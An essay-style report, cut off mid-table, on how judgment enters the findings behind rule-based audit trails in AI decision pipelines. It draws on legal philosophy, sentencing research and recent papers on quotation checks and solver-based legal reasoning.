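# Discretionary judgment behind rule-based audit trails in AI pipelines

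## What a rule-based audit trail records

Public bodies, insurers and hospitals use written rules to decide many cases, such as who receives a benefit, which bills to pay and which patients need a scan. Programmers have been turning such rules into software for decades. In 1986, a group of computer scientists wrote out the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program that a machine could run (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, *Confidently Wrong*, 2026). For most of the time since, software could work out what followed from facts such as an applicant's age and household, but a clerk had to read the letters and type those facts in. Language models can now read the letters instead.

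In a hybrid pipeline, a learned model supplies facts or scores, and explicit rules turn them into a decision. The rules are applied by a rule engine, software that always gives the same output for the same inputs. As it runs, the pipeline stores an audit trail, which records the inputs, the conditions found true or false, the rule applied, the outcome, the time, and the software versions.

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose among outcomes that the stated rules leave open. A rule engine has no discretion, but the findings it takes as input may involve a good deal of it, and audit trails differ in how much of that discretion they show.

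### The home-care example

Take an invented benefit. A council grants a home-care allowance if the applicant (A) is 65 or over, (B) needs substantial help with daily activities and (C) has nobody at home able to give it. Each lettered part is a condition, something that must be true or false of the case. In logical notation the rule is

$$\text{grant} = A \land B \land C$$

so of the eight possible combinations of true and false, exactly one leads to payment.

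An applicant sends in a form, a letter from her doctor and the report of a home visit. The pipeline passes these documents to a language model and prompts it about each of the three conditions in turn. For each one, the model returns a condition judgment, which is a finding by a person or a model that a condition is or is not met in a given case. The rule engine combines the three judgments, and the software writes the log.

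| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Documents | application form; doctor's letter; home-visit report |
| Rule | home-care allowance, version 3: grant if A and B and C |
| A: aged 65 or over | true |
| B: needs substantial help with daily activities | **false** |
| C: nobody at home able to give it | true |
| Result | rule not satisfied; allowance refused |
| Time and versions | 14 October 2026, 10:32; rule engine 2.1; model version 7 |

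Given the finding that B was not met, this log fully explains the refusal, since the rule requires all three conditions. Anyone can check that logic, and an auditor can replay the case by running the rules again on the stored findings, which will produce a refusal every time. The log also shows that B was the pivotal condition, because the council would have paid if that finding had been reversed, whereas reversing A or C would not have changed the outcome.

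The log does not record why the model found B false. Suppose the doctor wrote that the applicant washes and dresses herself on most days but needs someone with her on the bad ones. Two careful readers could disagree about whether that is substantial help, because "substantial" has what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture, meaning that in borderline cases the word alone does not settle whether it applies. A replay cannot expose this difficulty because it starts from "B: false" and tests only what comes after.

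### What working systems store

The log above is deliberately bare, and engineers can record more. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, divides the exchange between the two into small steps. A rule issues a request, for instance to read a document. The software stores the model's answer as a receipt, with its date, the prompt, the model and the inputs. Another rule then either accepts the answer as a fact or rejects it and records the reason. Because the software reuses a stored answer when the same request comes up again, an auditor can repeat a whole run without calling the model.

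One of the catalogue's five governing principles is that rules decide. Under this principle, rules determine whether a statement counts, which step comes next and when a task is complete, but not always what a statement should be. Handschuh and colleagues describe several tools, including a model call that judges a single criterion and returns "yes", "no" or "unclear" with a reason. The rules then use that verdict. Condition B would go to a call of this kind.

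*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for checking medical bills that uses rules for every question that depends only on structured data: which edition of the fee catalogue was in force on the treatment date, whether a billed code exists, whether the quantity exceeds the maximum, and whether two codes exclude each other. The model's only task is to classify whether, under the applicable rule, the clinical notes support each billed item, contradict it, or lack required information.

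For either of the first two answers, the model must supply a verbatim quotation from the notes, and the software checks that the quotation appears there. If it does not, the software marks the finding incomplete and will not approve the bill. The software records the quotation, a code for each finding, and the model's original verdict next to the one that took effect. In the home-care case, the record would show the doctor's sentence about good and bad days beside "B: false", which would help anyone reviewing the refusal.

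Hölter and colleagues acknowledge that this gain has limits. The quotation check establishes only that some text is present, so a single matching letter or digit would pass even if it had no bearing on the question. In a trial with four models on 36 invented cases, the check overrode 21 verdicts across two versions of the pipeline, and 19 of those had been correct. In one case, the notes stated that no examination had taken place. The model correctly found that this contradicted the bill but gave no quotation, so the software marked the case as impossible to evaluate instead of correctly rejecting it.

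The design also did not make decisions reliably more accurate. Compared with simply giving the model the whole task, the full pipeline matched the expected outcome more often for two models (22 cases against 19, and 33 against 32) and less often for the other two (28 against 35, and 28 against 32). With only 36 cases and a single run for each model, I would not read much into the direction of the smaller differences. More importantly, the catalogue describes a minor wound as "small, superficial, uncomplicated", and Hölter and colleagues concede that such a list can be read in different ways, so a model that departs from the expected answer is not necessarily wrong.

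### Why organisations choose this design

The usual reason for using rules is consistency, since a language model that decides whole cases can change without notice. Simpson and colleagues, who work for Aethis, a company testing its own rule engine, found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, under the same model name and with the same prompt. Although the score improved, anyone who had certified the system in March was running a different system in April.

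The questions involved nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". On a similar set about an invented spacecraft law, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right in March. When the researchers asked each of the seven missed questions ten times, the model gave no correct answers in 70 attempts, though most of these failures had disappeared by April. The rule engine matched its own rules in all 225 benchmark scenarios, as a deterministic program should. The model and the engine both received the facts as structured data, so this part of the study tested how well they applied rules but not how well they read documents.

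In a second part, which did include reading, a model extracted the facts from 949 legal questions in a public benchmark and the engine applied the rules. Together they answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. The error rate was 3.0% on questions that required combining several distinct requirements and 5.4% on those that depended on classifying a single clause. Simpson and colleagues observe that in the second group, the engine's work can amount to "the LLM extractor's binary judgement, run through a one-clause rule". Deciding whether someone needs substantial help is a similar kind of judgment.

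Rule-based systems are also cheap to run. Once somebody has written the rules, the Aethis engine evaluates a case in under a millisecond for almost nothing, so most of the expense is in reading the documents. Handschuh and colleagues compared a hybrid, which extracts the facts once and then applies rules to them, with a model working alone on a portfolio of 100 agreements comprising 376 documents. Extracting the facts cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid becomes cheaper after about 37 questions if running the rules is free. The hybrid also answered all ten test questions correctly, while the model alone, at a low effort setting, failed all six that required a complete list. But the model alone made no errors on single decisions or four-step chains of reasoning. A benefits office gains less from the hybrid than the owner of a fixed portfolio does,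 because every applicant brings new documents that the office must pay to process.

Organisations that expect an inspection also have an obvious reason to want a pipeline that records its rule and its findings for every case. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, which calls for organisations to keep records that support oversight. The paper uses "audit trail" more broadly, for a ledger of a model's whole life that includes who approved its release. The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

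### Two questions inside "traceable"

Simpson and colleagues describe every determination by their system as "fully auditable", meaning that each outcome can be traced to the rule that produced it, and that rule to a quoted clause of the legislation. For the home-care refusal, the trail would lead from "refused" to condition B, and then to the paragraph of the council's regulations that contains the words "substantial help". This is useful, but it only connects the refusal to the law, and the applicant disputes how her doctor's letter was read.

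Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back through the record to the rule and inputs that produced it. The term covers two separate things, which rule produced the outcome and what made that rule's conditions true or false. The home-care log fully identifies the rule but contains no record of what made its conditions true or false.

*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic as inherently auditable. It defines traceability as the capacity to log the chain of reasoning so that auditors can reconstruct which rules or inferences contributed to an outcome. This definition mostly addresses the first question. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also requires an account of how and why a system was built, and of the human decision processes behind its mechanical operation. With the log above, a council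 could meet the survey's definition but fall well short of the broader one.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a paper about software releases, further distinguishes provenance, traceability and justifiability. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, traceability how things relate to one another, and justifiability whether the evidence available at the time justified the step. Only a test of justifiability can have a negative result. The distinction also applies fairly well to case decisions. A link from the refusal to "B: false" shows that the two entries are related, but the link would be the same if the model had misread the letter.

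*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, distinguishes explaining how a system reached a conclusion from justifying that conclusion. A judge may consult an expert on a technical matter, as a bank consults a scoring agency, but cannot justify a ruling merely by noting that the expert has decided. An audit trail entry such as "The model found B false" likewise records the model's decision without justifying it.

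### Accountability and the places where judgment enters

Organisations often offer traceability as a means to accountability, a word used more loosely in everyday speech than in scholarship. This report uses the definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, a body entitled to an answer, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it can pass judgment. The actor may face consequences, ranging from a fine or a lost post to having the forum block or amend the decision.

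Bovens deliberately included consequences in his definition of accountability, although some scholars would stop at reporting and debate. In his view, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Transparency alone does not meet his definition, since publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it. The later paper *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps this outline and also divides the relationship into steps that begin with a duty to give reasons.

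Bovens has people and organisations in mind as actors, so in the home-care case the actor is the council, and the forum might be an appeal tribunal. The tribunal would have little to ask about the step from the findings to the refusal, and its questions would concern choices made outside that step. In their own system, Simpson and colleagues guarantee that step, the correct execution of rules already written, but say they do not guarantee the retrieval of the source texts or their translation into code.

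Someone translated the council's regulations into statements a computer can execute (formalisation) and had to decide whether a frail husband counts as "able" to give help. Someone also chose which documents the model would see. To turn those documents into facts, the model selected some sentences, left out others, and classified the help they describe as "substantial" or not. Even a checklist that looks objective can include an item that depends on an assessor's impression, as some clinical decision rules do. If the model returns a score for B instead of true or false, someone set the threshold above which the score counts as true. Where two rules or an exception might apply, a person or a program has to decide which one governs. If the log includes a written reason for the finding, the model generated that too, and it may not match how the model reached its answer. If a caseworker reviews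 the result before the letter goes out, she has to judge when to overrule it.

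## Why applying a rule takes judgment

A council worried about condition B could tighten the rule by defining "substantial help" as help with at least two daily activities on at least four days a week, which would settle many cases. But someone would still have to decide whether a neighbour who waits outside the bathroom in case of a fall is giving help, and how many bad days a week a doctor means by "most days are fine". If the council defined those terms too, someone would have to apply the new definitions.

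In *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished understanding, which supplies rules, from judgment, the ability to tell whether a particular thing falls under a rule. He argued that any general instruction on how to judge would itself be a rule, and applying it would again take judgment. This regress ends only when someone recognises that a case falls under a rule without using a further rule to settle it. Kant's examples were a physician, a judge and a ruler who know their rules well enough to teach them but still misapply them, because they lack either natural talent or practice on real cases.

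The argument shows that this step exists, but not that it is hard. Condition A only requires reading a date of birth, after which a computer can do the rest, but condition B requires a classification on which careful people disagree. Kant thought that people with weak judgment could never do without examples, and a developer who cannot write a rule for "substantial" can likewise give the model worked examples. These may improve its findings, but the model still has to compare each new case with them.

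### Settled cores and doubtful edges

Legal philosophers usually discuss this problem using an example from Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate rules at all. He called the cases that share only some features with the standard instances the "penumbra". Deduction cannot settle these cases, because someone must first decide whether the thing in question is a vehicle. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, so whoever applies the rule must take responsibility for that decision.

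A man who cannot leave his bed without two people lifting him clearly "needs substantial help" under the home-care allowance rule. A woman who does everything for herself except the heavy shopping presumably does not. An applicant with good days and bad days is a borderline case. A bare log has the same kind of entry for all three, so an auditor cannot tell a finding that anyone would have made from one that could easily have gone the other way.

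Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters even in a rule's core cases. His example was a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He doubted that the word "vehicle" could settle whether the rule excludes it. He thought ordinary cars seem like easy cases only because a noisy car would defeat the rule's purpose whether that purpose was quiet or pedestrian safety.

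Fuller's other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, falls asleep sitting upright. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law applies only to the first man. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined only the second would be unfaithful to the law.

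The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer largely sides with Hart on language in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). Fuller's truck is a good example only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule relevant. Words therefore have meaning before anyone asks about purpose, and Fuller's cases show that following a clear meaning can produce a foolish result. Whether officials may then depart from the words is a separate question, on which legal systems can differ.

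In a hybrid pipeline, a finding can hide this choice. For example, an applicant with two broken wrists might need someone to wash, dress and feed her for six weeks. She plainly needs substantial help, though the council may have created the allowance for people with lasting frailty. The rule engine will pay if it receives "B: true", but a model given information about the scheme's aims might return "B: false" because she will soon recover. The model would then have added an exception that nobody enacted, and the log would record this as an ordinary finding. A human assessor could do the same.

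### What kind of discretion the model has

People who say that an official "has discretion" can mean quite different things. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, separated three of them:

- **Judgment.** A lieutenant tells a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order sets a standard, but the sergeant has to work out who meets it.
- **Finality.** A baseball umpire decides whether the runner or the ball reached second base first, and no other official can reverse the call.
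- **Freedom from standards.** The lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men. The sergeant can still choose foolishly, but the order gives no standard for the choice.

Dworkin called the last of these discretion in the strong sense, and denied that judges have it even when no rule settles the case. His best-known example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a man had murdered his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The wording of the statute entitled him to inherit, but the New York court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin held that such principles bind judges as law. Hart held that a judge in the penumbra has to make a choice that existing law does not dictate.

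When a model decides condition B, it has discretion in the sense of judgment, since the prompt gives it a standard that it cannot apply mechanically. Whether it also has finality depends on the council. If a caseworker or tribunal reads the doctor's letter afresh, the model's finding is provisional. If reviewers only rerun the rules on the stored findings, that finding is final in practice, even though the applicant has a formal right of appeal.

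Freedom from standards is harder to assess. The council must follow its regulations and any case law on them, so nobody has authorised the model to choose freely. But if the prompt contains only the words "substantial help", the model must decide where to draw the line, because no official has. The effect is close to strong discretion, although the council never granted it and may not know the model has it.

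Hude's *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law* proposes a design based directly on Hart. Coded rules would handle easy cases, and a language model would be used only where the rules don't settle the answer, which is where judges use discretion. Hude cautions that a language model's output can inform a legal decision but not replace one, because judges decide with authority and responsibility while a model only predicts likely text.

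The design also depends on the software detecting when the rules don't settle a case. It can do this when the code contains no matching rule, but detection is much harder when a rule seems to match and the doubt is about one of its words. In the home-care pipeline, the rule always requires a finding on B, and nothing in the code marks the applicant with good and bad days as a hard case.

### Discretion over facts

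Hart and Fuller argued mainly about what words mean. Jerome Frank, an American lawyer and later a federal appeals judge, thought that the greater uncertainty was in the facts. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), Frank wrote the conventional picture of a legal decision as a formula:

$$R \times F = D$$

Frank argued that the facts to which a court applies its rules are only what the trial judge or jury believes happened, after hearing witnesses who may be lying or mistaken. Even if the rules were certain, the decision would be no more certain than those beliefs.

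Strict rules still require this kind of judgment. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a police officer who may ticket all drivers going faster than 55 miles per hour, and nobody else. She cannot decide what speed is unlawful or excuse a driver with a good reason, but she determines how fast each car was going. Under such rules, officials spend most of their effort determining facts. Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, therefore treats rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. The speeding rule gives the legislature the power to set the limit and the officer the power to determine each car's speed.

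A log entry of "B: false" can combine two findings that lawyers would treat separately. The model may have interpreted the letter as meaning that the applicant's bad days are rare, which is a finding about her life. Or it may have interpreted the letter as meaning that they come twice a week, but classified needing help that often as less than substantial. She would contest the first finding with evidence, such as a daughter's diary, and the second with an argument about the regulations. If the log records only true or false for B, she cannot tell which of these to prepare.

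### The case that rules constrain

Rules are stronger than these arguments can make them seem. Frank and some other legal realists, American critics of formal legal reasoning, came close to holding that a judge who sees the parties and their troubles will reach the result she prefers, whatever the rule. Schauer answers that experience has repeatedly refuted this. American courts protect the speech of Nazis and Klansmen under the First Amendment, which they would be far less likely to do if they judged each speaker on the merits.

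Schauer defines a rule as an entrenched generalisation, one that officials follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds drive. An official who applies it to a responsible fifteen-year-old is following the rule, because its purpose alone would have allowed that teenager to drive. A rule engine follows rules in this sense without exception, which is an advantage for a council that fears favouritism.

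Schauer also argues that scholars have studied an unrepresentative sample of cases. Disputes tend to reach court when both sides have a plausible argument, so anyone who reads mainly court cases will think the law is more uncertain than it usually is. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, said that litigated cases are as unrepresentative of disputes as homicidal mania is of normal life. Most home-care applicants may likewise be clearly eligible or clearly ineligible, and a pipeline that handled them quickly and consistently would do a lot of good. But a council can't infer from this argument how many of its own cases are easy. To find out, it would need to have people assess a sample independently and see how often they agree.

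A vague word can have a precise meaning among the people who use it. Before American baseball's two leagues began playing each other during the regular season, their umpires called strikes differently under the same written rulebook, but an umpire in one league could not simply use the other's criteria. A council's assessors may similarly have come to agree that two bad days a week are enough to count as "substantial", so the word alone is weak evidence that they have wide discretion. This agreement offers less support for having a model apply the condition, because the assessors' shared understanding may not be written down. A council that replaced them could lose consistency that it had wrongly attributed to its rule.

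### Structuring discretion

Even if some judgment always remains, an organisation can control how people or models exercise it. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, made this case in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), which dealt largely with officials whose choices courts seldom see, such as police officers and prosecutors. He held that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. He wanted to remove unnecessary discretion but considered some discretion essential for fitting decisions to individual cases.

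Davis proposed confining discretion, structuring it and checking it. To confine it, the council could rule that anyone who needs help every day qualifies, so that assessors no longer decide those cases. To structure what remains, it could publish its policies, findings, reasons and past decisions, and treat similar applicants alike. A second official or a court could then check the result. An audit trail can supply some of this, especially if it stores the quoted evidence, as the medical billing pipeline of Hölter and colleagues does. But publishing reasons and precedents requires more than a list of true and false findings.

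Kant's regress still applies to Davis, since someone must decide what counts as needing help "every day". But less is left to judgment, and reviewers have something to compare that judgment with.

### Whether binding judges moved the choice elsewhere

Critics of sentencing reform in the United States suspected that limiting one official's discretion merely passes it to another. In 1984, after reading studies showing that different judges gave different sentences for similar offenses, Congress provided for binding federal guidelines. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) explains that the guidelines used a grid. One axis was the offender's criminal history, and the other was an offense level based on the crime of conviction and further facts such as the quantity of drugs. Each cell gave a narrow sentencing range, such as eight to fourteen months.

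The judge's last step was thus fairly close to a table lookup, but prosecutors had great influence over its inputs. They chose the charges, and in plea deals they could agree with the defence on facts that affected the sentence. The legal scholar Stephanos Bibas compared the system to a toothpaste tube, because reducing judges' discretion shifts it to prosecutors.

According to Lynch (2019), the guidelines were meant to limit plea bargaining by basing sentences on the "real offense", including conduct outside the charge. This required judges to look beyond the facts the parties had agreed on, and few did so regularly. In a 1996 survey cited by Starr and Rehavi, 8% of judges said they looked beyond plea agreements somewhat or very frequently, 25% said they never did, and the rest said they did so infrequently. In another survey that year, about three quarters of district judges and chief probation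 officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on final sentences.

Starr and Rehavi point out that "displaced discretion" is a slightly misleading name for this. Prosecutors already had almost unlimited discretion over charges, but their power grew because their choices now did more to determine the sentence.

Starr and Rehavi linked records from four federal agencies and followed cases from arrest to sentence to see where disparities arose. In 2007–2009, black men received sentences about 10% longer than white men with similar arrest offenses, criminal histories and other characteristics. The initial charging decision accounted for between half and all of the gap. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to charge black defendants as white defendants with an offense carrying a mandatory minimum sentence. Starr and Rehavi do not claim to have proved discrimination, because the cases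 may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

Earlier studies generally missed disparities that arose in charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding because they compared defendants with the same recommended guideline sentence, which already reflects the results of those steps. Replaying the home-care case would likewise miss any disparity that arose before the rule was applied.

These figures show where an important choice was made, but not that the guidelines moved it there. The data come from after *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 Supreme Court decision that made the guidelines advisory, and mandatory minimums come from separate statutes. *Booker* also allows a test of the opposite change, because it suddenly gave judges more freedom. The US Sentencing Commission reported that the gap between black and white defendants rose from 5.5% to 23.3% after the decision, and later revised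 the second figure to 19.5%. Starr and Rehavi, who measured the gap from arrest, found no increase, but they caution that there was no control group because *Booker* changed the law for nearly all federal cases at once.

Testing directly whether sentencing guidelines displace discretion from judges to prosecutors requires charging data from before and after the guidelines. *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) used such data from Minnesota, where state guidelines tightly bound judges from 1980 but did not restrict prosecutors. The study compared 1,273 convicted felons from 1978 with 1,369 and 1,738 from two later periods, all in the same eight counties. If discretion had moved in a way that undermined the reform, plea bargaining should have become more common, and race, sex or employment should have become better predictors of who got a good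 deal. Miethe concluded that such displacement is not inevitable and had not undone the reform's success, possibly because prosecutors work every day with the same judges and defence lawyers, who restrain them informally.

Later research is divided. A comparison of King County, Washington, with counties in Maryland contradicted Miethe and supported the view that strict guidelines shift substantial discretion to prosecutors. Maryland defendants more often pleaded a felony down to a misdemeanor, but these pleas affected sentences more in King County, so counting pleas alone would have been misleading.

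The thesis *Displaced Discretion* found that plea bargaining in the District of Columbia changed after sentencing guidelines were introduced, but found no significant evidence that discretion or disparity had moved to prosecutors. In *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, Vance, Bushway and colleagues (2019) compared 266 sentences from before the guidelines with 263 from after, all from the same court. The rate of charge bargaining had not changed, but they also measured how much a bargain affected the sentence, which the rate does not show.

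On balance, the sentencing research gives good reason to think that when a rule fixes the last step of a decision, the earlier steps have more influence on the outcome. It is much less clear that people use this influence to defeat the reform. The comparison with a benefits pipeline is also imperfect, because a prosecutor wants a conviction and a model reading a doctor's letter has no comparable stake, although the council that configures the model may have one if it is short of money.

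### From front-line officials to system designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced a similar shift inside public offices in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), mainly using the examples of Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once handled these cases individually, with some discretion over each one. Computers first guided their decisions and later processed most cases from start to finish. By then, much of the discretion had passed to the people who designed the systems and translated statutes into code. A designer's reading of an ambiguous clause affects everyone whose case the system handles, not only the people on one official's caseload.

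Traffic fines and student grants suited this treatment because they depend largely on data such as a measured speed or a parent's income. A hybrid pipeline extends automation to conditions like B, which brings back judgment in individual cases, now exercised by a model. The designers still have considerable power over the outcome because they choose the model, write the prompt, and decide what happens when the answer is "unclear", which the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues allows. They can send those cases to a caseworker, who will read the letter. If they instead treat "unclear" as "false", every borderline applicant loses, even though each log will show a correctly applied rule.

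## Turning case documents into facts

Before a rule engine can apply the home-care rule, a model has to turn the doctor's letter into entries that the engine can read. Handschuh and colleagues call their design for this step "Model as Sensor". The model records what a document states, and rules determine which of its entries count as facts.

### Checking a reading against a quotation

Their worked example is a two-sentence contract under Swiss law between Beta GmbH, the provider, and Acme AG, the customer. The program handles it in four steps:

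1. A rule finds a document marked as pending and issues a request to read it.
2. The model returns one row for each statement it finds. A row names a field, such as "customer", and gives a value and a verbatim quotation.
3. A program running beside the rule engine searches the document for the quotation and records whether it is there. It also records whether the value appears inside the quotation.
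4. A rule accepts the value if the document contains the quotation and if this kind of document is allowed to state that field. Other rules reject the remaining rows and store the reason.

A field missing from the model's output stays unknown instead of becoming false, and the software records a failed call separately from a rejected answer. Each accepted fact keeps a link to its source, so if a doctor withdrew a letter, the rules could withdraw everything based on it.

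The table below applies the rules in the example to five invented answers.

| Model's answer | Quotation supplied | Quotation in contract? | Value in quotation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: Acme AG | "Acme AG (the Customer)" | yes | yes | accepted, correct |
| Customer: Beta GmbH | "Beta GmbH (the Provider)" | yes | yes | accepted, **wrong** |
| Customer: Gamma AG | "Acme AG (the Customer)" | yes | no | accepted, **wrong** |
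| Customer: Acme AG | "Acme AG, the Customer" | no | yes | rejected, though correct |
| Governing law: Swiss law | "governed by Swiss law" | yes | yes | rejected, though correct |

The second answer swaps the parties. The quotation is genuine and the rules allow a contract to state who the customer is, so they accept a false fact. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible wrong value can pass every check in this design, and say that catching it takes a second reader, a person or a cross-check.

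The third answer gets through because no rule in the example uses the software's finding that "Gamma AG" does not appear in the quotation. The catalogue itself warns against such "decorative checks", which software computes and stores although nothing depends on them. Adding this check to the acceptance rule would stop the third answer but not the second.

Two correct answers fail. One fails because it misquotes the contract by a comma and a pair of brackets, and the other because whoever wrote the program left governing law off the list of things a contract may state.

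Searching for the value inside the quotation does not help with condition B, because the value is "false" and the doctor's letter does not contain that word. The model could return "false" with the quotation "washes and dresses herself on most days". Those words are in the letter and support the finding, but the quotation omits the rest of the sentence, about the bad days. The software can check the quotation but cannot detect what the model left out.

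In one variant of the design, several models answer the same question. The rules accept the answer if the models agree and mark it "unclear" if they don't. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Handschuh and colleagues warn that when one model checks another from the same family, using the same prompt, the two tend to go wrong together.

### When the extra step improves accuracy

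The catalogue's strongest result for this design is from the portfolio test described earlier, in which the hybrid produced complete lists and the model alone did not. A completeness check also ensured that none of the hybrid's answers was wrong without warning.

The gap probably has little to do with reading, since the model alone made no errors on single decisions. The hybrid was better at collecting facts from hundreds of documents without losing any. A benefits office mostly makes single decisions on a few documents each, so it is unlikely to see a similar gain. In a review of five clean documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents a run instead of 0.72 and took a third of the time.

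In synthetic intake interviews, a model applying the rules in its own prompt did about as well as the hybrid on questionnaires of up to 48 questions. It decided only 39 of 60 cases correctly at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, while the hybrid was right in all 770 of its runs across the different lengths. An office with a long form and many rules therefore has a better reason to separate reading from deciding than one with three conditions. However, most of the catalogue's measurements use synthetic material and one family of models, so the exact length at which the hybrid becomes more accurate may be different for real applicants.

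The quotation rule made a small open model of 8 billion parameters less accurate. The model extracted 60% of values correctly by itself and 45% inside the hybrid, because it often had the right value but could not copy the supporting words exactly. Hölter and colleagues had a similar problem with medical bills, where most of the verdicts their quotation check overrode had been correct.

Whoever sets the strictness of the check must choose between discarding more true facts and admitting more false ones. If the council's software treats a discarded fact as "not shown", the applicant could miss out on the allowance because of a misplaced comma in a quotation about her bad days.

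### How one extracted number can set a sentence

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal cases that goes further than quotation checks. Two model agents, one prompted to seek a conviction and the other an acquittal, each extract the facts from the same case. Another model converts these facts into logical statements. A program called a solver then checks whether the statements and the formalised statutes can all be true together.

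In Chen and colleagues' running example, a defendant hands over 10 grams of the drug MDMA, but both agents record the weight as 6.0 grams. The solver compares 6.0 with the 20-gram cut-off for a "relatively large quantity" and, because it is lower, selects the band of up to three years in prison. The discrepancy does not change the result, because 10 grams is also below the cut-off. The researchers do not comment on it, and it may be a mistake in writing up the example rather than a model's error.

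It would have mattered for another drug. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by the same team, gives the sentencing bands for methamphetamine. Less than 10 grams, with no aggravating circumstances, leads to at most three years, and 10 to 50 grams leads to at least seven. If the agents had recorded 10 grams of methamphetamine as 6, the solver would have reasoned correctly from the wrong amount and chosen the lower band, and a replay would have confirmed the result.

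The follow-up uses a version of the case in which the defendant sells 2 grams of methamphetamine, and this time the agents' misreadings change which articles the system applies. According to the case description, police arrested the man and he confessed. Both agents record that he gave himself up, so the system applies an article that lets a court reduce the punishment. The description also mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. Both agents record these as previous convictions, so the system applies an article that requires heavier punishment for repeat offenders.

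One of these errors helps the defendant and the other hurts him. The agents agreed on both despite their opposite instructions, so a rule that accepted any fact on which two readers agreed would have accepted both errors.

The prompt is another source of unsupported facts, because it instructs the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing and to be lenient about the quantity and other facts that affect severity. The stored facts list the man's earlier sentence as fixed-term imprisonment, although the case description mentions no earlier sentence. They also list his age as not provided and him as assumed to be an adult, although the description gives his date of birth.

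Leniency is a defensible policy when a criminal case is unclear, but this system puts it in the instructions to the model that extracts the facts, where someone reading the legal rules would not think to look. Under Model as Sensor, a missing fact would have stayed unknown, and someone would have had to write a visible rule for handling it.

In tests of an early version, Chen and colleagues found that the solver reduced the average error in predicted sentences from 25.3 months to 17.3. They also altered case facts, such as an offender's age, so that different general provisions of the criminal code should apply. The system identified 56.25% of the affected provisions, barely more than the 55.93% identified by DeepSeek-V3 without a solver. The researchers point out that errors in reading the facts carry through to the choice of statute, however good the logic is.

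### Translating legal text into logic

The drug case is one example, and it cannot show how common such errors are. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured them on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each test item pairs a clause $P$ with a statement $H$ about the agreement, and the task is to say whether the clause establishes the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They defined these answers strictly:

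- $H$ is established if $P \land \neg H$ is impossible.
- $H$ is contradicted if $P \land H$ is impossible.
- Otherwise the clause leaves $H$ open.

The items came from an existing dataset whose labels followed ordinary legal reading. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of them under the strict definitions, 71 changed from "established" to "open" and 18 from "contradicted" to "open". One clause, for example, lets the recipient use information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. A lawyer would probably conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Under the strict definitions, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause does not say that it does.

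Even annotators trained in formal reasoning found this hard. Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and they mostly disagreed about whether a clause established a statement or left it open.

The researchers then tested five models on 610 items, including variants written to supply the missing assumptions. In one condition, the model answered directly. In another, the model translated both texts into logic and a solver gave the answer. A third used the same translation, but the model worked out what the solver would conclude.

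| Model | Asked directly | Translation, then solver | Translation, then model |
|---|---|---|---|
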